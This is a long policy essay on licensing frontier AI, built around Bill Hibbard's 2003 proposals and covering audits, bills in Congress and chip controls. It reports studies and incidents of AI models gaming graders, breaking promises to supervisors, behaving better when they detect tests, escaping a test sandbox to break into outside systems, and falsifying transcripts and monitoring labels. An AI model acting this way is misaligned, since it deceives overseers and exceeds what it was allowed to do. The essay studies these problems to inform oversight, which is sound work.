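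The models' training also made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confession. With that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

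Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and failed to use it. One hidden behaviour was a way of cheating a grader by writing the answers to known tests into a program instead of solving the problem. A tool that picks out recognisable patterns in the network's activity found several related to the format of programming problems. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. A human official who did not know what to look for might easily make the same mistake.

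A real agency could do better or worse than these figures. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model well behind the best of late 2026, so a newer one would probably find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviours with narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops over a long training run. Every model they tested also had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment did not measure how often an investigator would report a fault in a sound model. Such false reports could be a serious problem, because the models that the researchers altered to be more honest often produced false confessions.

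Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself may narrow the search for biases. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a method of this kind from May 2026 that found more than a third of planted biases without a search for any particular one. An agency could use the method only if the developer had kept the earlier version and handed it over.

### Models that aim at the grader

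A model may learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of the goal its designers intended, by working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because a model that aims to do honest work and one that aims for high marks behave identically as long as the grader rewards honest work.

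The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They had a language model write thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts about a world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same task, without mentioning anybody's preferences in the instructions. The measure was

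rate of an action when the grader wants it − rate when the grader wants the opposite.

A model that ignores the grader should score about zero. When the researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table gives the share of cases in which it broke the promise.

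| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise less often than the early version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but more than twice as often as the early version when it believed the reverse. An inspector who tested only models with the first belief would have concluded that further training made the model more honest.

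The same trend appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The evidence was weaker in some tests, and the public version of o3 had safety training that these versions lacked. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training reliably removes reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full marks, which leaves the training nothing to correct.

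A reward-seeking model fits Hibbard's prediction better than the coin runner does, because it tries to satisfy its reward, but this should not reassure an inspector much. The model acts on its own estimate of what the grader will reward, which may be wrong. Unlike the machine Hibbard had in mind, it also usually stops receiving rewards at release. Inspecting the reward system cannot show what the model will do when it believes no grader is watching.

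An agency could use this method itself if it could retrain copies of the model from several stages of its development, which would take a fair amount of computing power. For the style tests alone, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 altered copies of each version of o3.

### Whether the result will last

Yudkowsky warned Hibbard that a machine might appear to work for as long as it lacked the power to do otherwise. Inspectors can look for signs of this by comparing successive checkpoints, as in the o3 study, and by testing the model in copies of the settings where it will work. *AI safety at the frontier*, a series of research summaries on the forum LessWrong, reported in its paper highlights of May and June 2026 that such tests, which replay real conversations or simulate real use, measure misbehaviour more accurately. To run them, inspectors need records of how people use the model, which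 raises privacy questions.

An AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, unlike a drug, which acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted the pattern of internal activity associated with noticing a test, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the effect, so that figure could be too low. The summaries on LessWrong also report that training data describing how safety tests work leads models to score as safer. Publishing an agency's inspection methods may therefore raise scores without improving conduct.

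Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and inspectors can read it. An incident in July 2026 showed both the value and the limits of this evidence. AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their enclosed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day earlier, but it was not running. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

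METR also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. A licensing law should probably require developers to keep a working copy of every covered model, or inspectors may be unable to check later why a model acted as it did.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, which makes reading its internal activity more important. One method uses a pair of language models. The first turns a snapshot of that activity into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*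 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and finding cases in which the model's internal activity indicated a belief that it was being tested, which its output did not mention. A simpler method is to look for one particular signal. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that automatic detectors can pick it up.

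Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But its interpretability team said in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An inspector can use such a tool to find faults, but finding none is weak evidence that the model has none.

Any inspection will miss some circumstances because nobody foresaw them. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a configuration error in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic blamed both its security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists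 a more general limitation of its safety argument. A model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and a trend across earlier checkpoints would not predict such a change.

### AIs that check other AIs

Hibbard expected machines to become too advanced for humans to inspect. One objection on the mailing list was that regulation would therefore limit AIs to designs officials could understand. Hibbard replied that once people have safe AIs, they can trust those AIs to design more intelligent ones and to verify the safety of each other's designs. He thought an AI rewarded for human happiness might ask an independently designed AI to check its work if it decided that this would make people happier.

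Part of this has come true. In *AuditBench*, an AI carried out more than 11,000 investigations, far more than human teams could have managed. But Hibbard's plan still needs a first safe AI, and people have to establish its safety without help from another safe AI. If they miss a fault, that AI may approve the same fault in its successors.

Hibbard came close to admitting this on 16 May 2003, when he wrote that AIs might design new AIs with slightly different values. He agreed with Goertzel that there could be "no absolute guarantee" that the drifting values would always serve people. His safeguard was to keep humans "in the loop". He argued that an AI whose reward depends on human happiness would have no motive to design one whose reward does not. This argument assumes that the first AI pursues its reward, which is what inspectors were supposed to find out.

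Current models are also imperfect inspectors. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from July 2026 in which leading models from several developers falsified labels used for monitoring AI. A reward-seeking inspector might report whatever it expected its own grader to reward. An agency can reduce these risks by using models from several companies and by planting known faults to see whether the models report them. It could also use the planted faults to measure the models' error rates.

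### What error rates do to a licence

An invented example shows how much those error rates matter. Suppose that 1,000 systems apply for a licence and 100 of them are faulty. Inspection catches 75% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound ones. It therefore passes 25 faulty systems and 855 sound ones, 880 in all, so 2.8% of the systems that pass are faulty. If an agency gives licences to 20 of these, chosen independently, the chance that at least one is faulty is

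1 − (855/880)^20 ≈ 44%.

Suppose inspection catches only 25% of the faulty systems, close to the 22.2% that the AI investigator achieved on the hardest models in *AuditBench*.

| | Catches 75% | Catches 25% | No inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems that pass | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Sound systems that pass | 855 | 855 | 900 |
| Faulty share of those that pass | 2.8% | 8.1% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one faulty system among 20 | 44% | 81% | 88% |

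Even the weaker inspection is useful if each faulty system does limited damage, because it keeps a quarter of them off the market. But if a single faulty system could cause a catastrophe, the weaker inspection is hardly better than none, and the stronger one still leaves a very large risk. Of the 70 systems that the weaker inspection flags, 45 are sound, so most of the developers affected would have a valid complaint.

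If a second team also caught 75% of faulty systems, and its mistakes were independent of the first team's, it would miss only about six of the remaining 25. But some faults are much harder to find than others. Using ordinary chat alone, the investigator in *AuditBench* found a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. In one of the models that opposed AI regulation, it found that opposition in only 1 of 16. Repeating that inspection would usually have missed it again. With a tool that describes the network's internal activity in words, the investigator found it in 14 of 16 attempts. An agency that inspects a system twice should therefore use a different method each time.

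## Granting or refusing a licence

After an inspection, somebody with legal power has to decide from the evidence whether the developer may build or use the machine. In his message of 29 May 2003, Hibbard described a strict and a looser way to organise that decision. Either would be temporary, because he thought governments would have to enforce the law only until the singularity, his word for the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people. After that, the machines would be responsible for enforcement, and he hoped they would be safe.

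### One government project

Under the strict regime, only the government may develop a covered system, although owners of "mundane" learning programs can still get exemptions. The government runs one large project to build safe AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Private companies can supply staff, and several teams inside the project can work on competing designs. Inspectors check every design against the rule on rewards, and the National Academies oversee the review. Hibbard wanted the project to have huge resources, partly because talented designers would then be less tempted to join an illegal one.

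A single publicly funded project with several competing designs has advantages. An agency can watch one project more closely than thirty, and teams with public money don't have to release an unfinished machine to satisfy investors. Competing designs also provide a fallback if one fails. In 1944 the physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium would not work in the gun-type bomb they had planned. They could switch to a design that used explosives to crush the plutonium because another group was already working on it. An AI project with several designs could similarly drop an unsafe one and continue with the others.

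The strict regime gives the most powerful machines to a government and forbids anyone else to build a rival. The main risk is that the government would use them to pursue political and military power. Hibbard himself had written earlier in May that governments would build machines for this purpose, and on 29 May he added that an AI's values would reflect those of the institution that created it. His safeguard was "an aggressive public movement for safe AI", like the consumer and environmental movements, that would control the government through elections.

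The Manhattan Project is a poor model for that kind of control because the government hid it from the public and nearly all of Congress, and voters cannot direct a project they don't know about. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. A government AI project would have to publish at least its purpose and its rewards, and let its critics in Congress inspect the rest.

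In his 2005 critique of SIAI's collective volition, Hibbard predicted that if SIAI were the first to develop true AI, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited the case of George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The device threatened the government's ability to read foreign codes, and officials ordered Davida to keep it secret. They withdrew the order in 1978 after protests. Hibbard used the case to argue that SIAI could not ignore politics, but it is also a warning about giving the state a monopoly.

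A government that builds the machine and also judges its safety has a conflict of interest. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics thought the commission was too lenient, and in 1974 Congress passed a law to separate the two jobs. The National Academies are independent of the government, but they can only give advice, so they could not order a president to stop.

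State control of AI is again under discussion in Washington. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 proposed a federal programme to develop options for overseeing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. As an intelligence chief, Clayton represents the side of government whose motives Hibbard trusted least, although the force is far from a Manhattan Project.

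### Licensed private projects

The looser regime keeps the government project and allows others beside it. It would work roughly like this:

1. A private project that wants to build a covered system gets a licence, and inspectors join its design team.
2. The designers have to convince the inspectors that the design complies with the rule on rewards.
3. The design goes through the same review as the government's own, again under the National Academies.
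4. If the designers and the inspectors disagree, a court decides.

Hibbard did not say how long a licence would last or what would end it.

This arrangement avoids a monopoly and gives other teams some chance of exposing any mistaken idea officials have about what makes a machine safe. But licensed companies would race each other, and the agency would need many more inspectors. The government would also compete with the companies it licensed. Its officials could delay a rival or pass the rival's methods to their own project. The licensing agency would therefore have to be independent of the government project, with penalties for inspectors who carry designs from one to the other.

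Inspectors inside a team see decisions as people make them. If a company doubles the weight of one grader after a disappointing test, an embedded inspector can ask why on the same day, while an outsider may find only a line in a log months later. But inspectors who spend years with a team may come to see its problems as the team does.

Courts are less suited to this work. A dispute between expert witnesses can easily outlast the commercial life of an AI model, so the most important question is whether the developer may use the model while the case continues. Under Hibbard's rule the developer presumably may not, because the designers have not yet made their case.

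### The burden of proof

Suppose inspectors examine 100 systems. They show that 10 are faulty and 20 are sound, but cannot settle the other 70, of which 7 are faulty. If the agency has to prove danger before it refuses a licence, 90 systems get one, including the 7 with undetected faults. If developers have to prove safety, as Hibbard proposed, only 20 systems get a licence, all of them sound, but the law keeps 63 other sound systems off the market.

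Who bears the burden of proof matters more as inspection gets harder, because more cases end in doubt. Searches for hidden goals in AI models still fail often, so at present the outcome of most applications would probably depend on who bears that burden.

Hibbard did not say how strong the proof had to be, and the answer should depend on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a sound system does an amount of good *B*, a faulty one does an amount of harm *H*, and the chance of a fault is *p*. A licence does more good than harm on average if

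(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*.

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the stronger inspection passed 855 sound systems and 25 faulty ones. Licensing them all is worthwhile only if *H* is less than about 34 times *B* (855/25). With the weaker inspection, which passed 75 faulty systems, the limit is about 11 times. A tutoring program might fall within either limit, but a system that could shut down a country's electricity would probably exceed both, and its developers would have to offer much better evidence or go without a licence.

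### What nuclear licensing relies on

When people doubted that officials could judge AI designs, Hibbard pointed to nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has several things that an AI agency would lack. One is a set of standards that engineers can test. For example, a reactor must be able to survive a broken pipe that drains its cooling water. Under the traditional rule, the calculated temperature of the metal around the fuel must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Engineers check the calculation against experiments with heated rods. The NRC can reject a design that comes out at 2,300 °F without debating the designers' intentions.

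AI has no equivalent limit. A developer can report that a model cheated in 2% of its tests, but no accepted theory connects that figure to the chance of a disaster after release, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. An agency could set a limit of 1%, but it would be largely arbitrary.

Reactor failures are also easier to observe than those of AI agents. A stuck valve changes pressures and temperatures, and many faults show up while they are still small. A faulty AI agent can hide the evidence, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some of their transcripts.

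Nuclear regulators can also draw on the record of past incidents, and reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators made much the same mistake and about half the core melted. They had not been warned about the Ohio incident. A record of incidents is useful only if somebody analyses it and passes on the lessons, which the industry and the NRC worked harder to do after Three Mile Island.

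Such a record is starting to build for AI, including the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. But while a valve that stuck in 1977 is good evidence about the same kind of valve in another plant, a fault in one AI model may be much weaker evidence about its successor, which has different training and greater abilities. An agency could start collecting incidents immediately, but it would have to be careful about estimating failure rates from them.

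Two features of nuclear licensing would transfer fairly well. The first is that the NRC stations its own inspectors at the plants and has traditionally moved them on after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the operator. This is much the same as Hibbard's embedded inspectors, with a sensible protection added. The second is licensing in stages, which traditionally meant that a company needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it.

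An AI agency could require permission before a large training run, before the company uses the model internally and before release. The first decision would cover the reward system and security. The later two would cover the trained model, because the reward does not determine its goals. The first decision would matter more than it does for nuclear reactors, because a thief could copy the model's file or an employee could start it up even if the agency refused permission to run it, whereas a reactor without permission would sit idle.

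### Whether voters and legislators can judge

Both of Hibbard's regimes leave the final decision to elected governments, and some of his opponents thought this was a mistake. Samantha Atkins, another member of the SL4 list, wrote to Hibbard on 21 May 2003 that his faith in the public was touching. She said the vast majority of Americans believe in demons, cannot find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra.

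Eight days later Yudkowsky told Hibbard that "there is no divine right of democracy". He thought elections give people faith in their own judgement without improving it. He wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows", and that this makes it dangerous. He cited the happiness rule Hibbard had just drafted as an example of the fatal mistakes a democracy would make. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and replied that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI.

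Atkins's argument would count equally against democratic control of reactors and medicines. Voters control those indirectly, by electing legislators who set up an agency and pay experts to run it. But engineering alone cannot determine how much risk a society should accept or who should benefit, and a person who is bad at algebra has as much right to a view on those questions as anyone else.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a law that spells out technical details, as the happiness rule shows, but weaker against one that sets up an agency and a procedure. Legislators' ignorance still matters in the second case, because they control the agency's budget and can overrule it.

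On 29 May, Hibbard argued for democracy on grounds that did not depend on voters being clever. He said that people naturally resist changes that others force on them, and that anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe outcome for it should also respect people enough to ask for their consent. His practical reason was that if an AI grew quickly without immediately eliminating human governments, a frightened public and its leaders might respond with force, in "a sort of 'national security war over AI'".

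Expert approval is no substitute for consent. In 1989 the NRC licensed the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island to run at full power, after its owner spent almost $6 billion on it. But state and county officials would not support the evacuation plans, and the plant closed without ever selling power commercially.

Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky who but governments could enforce SIAI's design, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, written for that year's Singularity Summit. SIAI would not need governments if it built AI first, but Hibbard doubted that it could. In the 2005 critique, he listed its competitors as Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government.

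SIAI's collective volition partly addressed consent, since the machine would try to work out what humanity as a whole wanted, but nobody could refuse it beforehand. SIAI allowed that its machine might fail to find a reliable common will and so decide not to create superintelligent minds. Hibbard pointed out that this would not prevent other groups from creating them.

Hibbard was right about the need for enforcement, because a careful design in one laboratory doesn't prevent a careless one elsewhere. Yudkowsky eventually turned to governments too. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. A ban doesn't require officials to judge designs, so his proposal did not mean he now thought they could.

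### Review boards

Others at SIAI moved towards regulation sooner. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the institute, proposed a kind of licensing by experts. Their paper *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* argued that research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human or greater ability across many fields, is unethical without careful safety design in advance. They compared such research to medical experiments with all of humanity as the subjects, and added that a machine modelled on the human mind might itself suffer in experiments.

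Yampolskiy and Fox wanted boards of AI experts with ethical training to examine each research proposal. Work on narrow AI, such as sorting mail or checking spelling, could go ahead. The board would restrict work that might lead to AGI, with measures ranging from supervision to funding limits to a complete ban. Boards would encourage safety research as long as its risks were in proportion to its benefits.

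They cited two precedents. Institutional review boards have overseen medical and social research at universities since the 1970s and have changed how scientists run experiments, although the boards have little formal power to enforce their decisions. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference drew up rules for transferring genes between species, including a ban on cloning certain pathogens. Scientists have largely followed the rules.

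A board looks at a project before the work starts, when little is lost by stopping it, and its members would understand more than most legislators. But American review boards get much of their influence from research funding, and a company that spends its own money can often avoid them. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether this changed their moods. Cornell University, whose researchers took part, decided that its board did not need to review the experiment, because the company had run it for its own purposes. The largest AI projects are also private, so a board for them would need legal powers.

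The line between narrow and general AI has been hard to draw in advance. Developers who trained large networks to predict the next word of a text got models that could also translate and write programs. A board that read only the description of the task, which sounds about as narrow as checking spelling, might well have approved them. Combining the board's judgement with a threshold on computing power would be safer.

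A later survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), listed regulation among the most promising measures for the medium term. For the long term, Sotala and Yampolskiy put more hope in machines that learn human values or have human-like minds. Kaj Sotala worked at Hibbard's old opponent, SIAI, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and was now recommending a version of Hibbard's policy.

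### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a change from a bipartisan draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

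Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only bill that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which they write would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Independent verification organisations would do the evaluations. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and wanted the law to require them.

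The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, comes closer to Hibbard's embedded inspectors. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them publicly or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

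The outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes incident reporting and civil penalties. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Her position is close to Hibbard's view that designers should bear the burden of proof.

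The draft goes further than Hibbard in one respect. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would start only after 18 months. If the cost of a given level of performance kept falling 13-fold a year, it would drop almost 50-fold in that time.

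Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act requires the least. The original version, from July 2026, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorted developers into tiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Its requirements included model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum GreaterWrong, called it "a visibility bill at heart", though with an emergency power behind it. Trahan's revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards.

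| Proposal | What the government controls | Who examines the system |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's looser regime | Building any covered system | Inspectors in the design team, under the National Academies |
| MONITOR Act | Release, which needs approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal and public deployment, after tests against federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company |
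| FRONTIER Act, revised | Dangerous models, which it can block | Independent verification organisations |

When officials are unsure or busy, a model waits if the developer needs approval, but if the government only has a power to block, the model is released unless somebody acts. In this respect, MONITOR is closest to Hibbard's burden of proof. But a licence for release comes too late for some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so during an internal test, before the question of releasing them to customers arose. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment might have caught the problem, depending on whether an internal test counts as deployment.

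Examiners' independence also depends on who appoints them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, which is why the NRC employs its own inspectors.

These proposals revive much of Hibbard's system of inspection but leave out rewards, which he most wanted inspected. Neither the SAFE AI Act's sponsors nor Hashim and colleagues mention rewards in describing them, and the duties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act concern a developer's risks, audits and incidents. Government evaluators inside a company might ask for its reward models and training logs, but permission to test a finished model does not automatically include access to these records and models. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that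 gives evaluators access to everything that produces the reward.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Some of the pressure for these rules comes from the industry. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law for the leading companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

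Like Hibbard's proposal, the plan includes embedded inspectors. Its power over training would apply earlier than a licence for release. It would leave AI development in private hands, as his looser regime does. As outlined, though, the plan addresses model risks and the speed of research without singling out rewards.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large companies seek rules that they can easily afford and their rivals can't. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in tests and staff. That is 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but 40% for one that spends $50 million. Large companies also know more about AI than the officials do, and can offer to help write the standards.

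A threshold can address much of the concern that licensing would protect leading companies from competition. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, yearly audits applied only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A power to block risky training would also affect the leading companies first, including Anthropic. It would protect them from competition only if rivals had to meet the same requirements while still far behind.

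Capture can also take the form of weak rules. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are under existing law. He suspected that the company's business interests had prevailed. Amodei called for considerably more in a plan he published a month later, so Anthropic's support for a rule doesn't prove that the rule is bad. But legislators would be wise to judge each clause by whether it could stop Anthropic itself from training or releasing a model.

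## Finding projects that hide from the inspectors

A licensing agency can examine only the developers who apply to it, and a developer who expects a refusal may not apply. In his message of 29 May 2003, Hibbard called enforcement "a hard problem". He proposed to find unlicensed projects by looking for the large computers and expert designers they could hardly do without.

Earlier that month, Hibbard had told Yudkowsky that nobody had kept important algorithms secret for long, and that powerful organisations would certainly get the algorithms for intelligence. If those algorithms spread, hardware is easier to control than they are.

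### Chips that need a certificate

Hibbard wanted the law to regulate chip manufacturers, because few companies can make computer chips but anyone can buy them. Every chip faster than N/M operations per second would contain a circuit that detects when the chip is part of a large cluster working on a tightly coupled problem, meaning one whose parts must constantly exchange results. The chip would then stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Hibbard took the idea from TCPA, a scheme of the time that he opposed and described as a plan to put copyright protection in every chip.

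A stricter rule would allow chips above the limit to be supplied only to certified, inspected server centres. Hibbard thought most people would hardly notice, because they needed local computing power mainly for pictures and sound.

He suggested 1,000 or 10,000 for M, which gives two possible limits:

10^15 ÷ 1,000 = 10^12 operations per second

10^15 ÷ 10,000 = 10^11 operations per second

M is also the number of unrestricted chips that someone would need to reach N. The table compares some devices with the more generous limit, but only roughly, because the makers count different kinds of operation.

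| Device | Operations per second | Multiple of the 10^12 limit |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 (2000) | 6.2 × 10^9 | 0.006 |
| PlayStation 5 (2020) | 1.0 × 10^13 | 10 |
| iPhone 15 Pro (2023), AI circuits only | 3.5 × 10^13 | 35 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 990 |

With Hibbard's original numbers, his sales rule would let Apple sell a 2023 phone only to an inspected server centre. Those numbers are now too low to be useful, but the method still works with new ones. A machine must run at about 3.2 × 10^18 operations per second to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations within a year. If N is set to that speed and M to 10,000, the limit for a single chip (N/M) is 3.2 × 10^14 operations per second. That limit covers the H100 but not phones or consoles.

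The circuit itself is more doubtful. Climate simulations also run as tightly coupled problems on large clusters, and a chip cannot detect what reward a program is using, so weather centres would need certificates too. A developer might also split the training between many small clusters that exchange results only occasionally. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that this kind of decentralised training is increasingly successful, and counts it among the main difficulties in finding hidden AI work.

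If officials can switch off a chip, so can a thief with the right key. Nvidia raised this objection publicly in August 2025, when it argued against building "kill switches" into its products. Under a certificate system, a single stolen key would put hospitals and banks at risk unless each chip could keep running for some weeks after its certificate lapsed, but that delay would also help a hidden project.

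### A million game consoles

Hibbard tested his own plan with the case of Saddam Hussein and the million PlayStation 2 consoles. Sony rated the console at 6.2 billion floating-point operations per second, so together they come to

10^6 × 6.2 × 10^9 = 6.2 × 10^15,

or about six times N. Each console is far below the chip limit and would contain no certificate circuit, so on paper the plan fails.

In practice the machine would perform very poorly. The console had 32 megabytes of main memory and, with an adaptor, a network connection of 100 megabits per second. An H100 can exchange data with its neighbours tens of thousands of times faster. On a problem whose parts must constantly exchange results, the consoles would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. They would do better on work that divides into separate pieces. In 2010 the US Air Force linked 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles into a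 computer with about half the speed of N, and used it for jobs such as processing radar images.

The million consoles would also be hard to hide. At roughly 40 watts each, they would draw 40 megawatts, enough for a town, in what Hibbard imagined as a remote province of Kazakhstan. Somebody would have to buy them, ship them and wire them together. A project can avoid a limit on chip speed by using slow chips, but it then needs more chips, power, shipping and wiring.

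### Tracking chips after the sale

Congress is close to requiring a weaker check than Hibbard's circuit, one that would verify where a chip is but not what it does. The Chip Security Act aims to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill allows for inspections of buildings, statements by companies or "pings" from the chips.

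A ping relies on the speed of light. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

distance ≤ ½ × reply time × 200 km per millisecond.

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Suppose a buyer has registered a chip in Singapore but moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Its reply to a server in Singapore takes at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. The buyer can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so their best hope is to extract the chip's secret key and answer from a computer left in Singapore.

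The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that people at Nvidia had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

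The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. This was the last approval the three bills needed to be included, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

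In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, found two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill refers to "periodic" audits, which an owner may be able to predict, whereas inspectors need to arrive at random or at very short notice. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose any requirement. For Hibbard's purposes, a larger gap is that the text Rehman quotes applies only to chips that leave the United States or move within a foreign country. It would not cover an unlicensed project in Nevada with chips from an American dealer.

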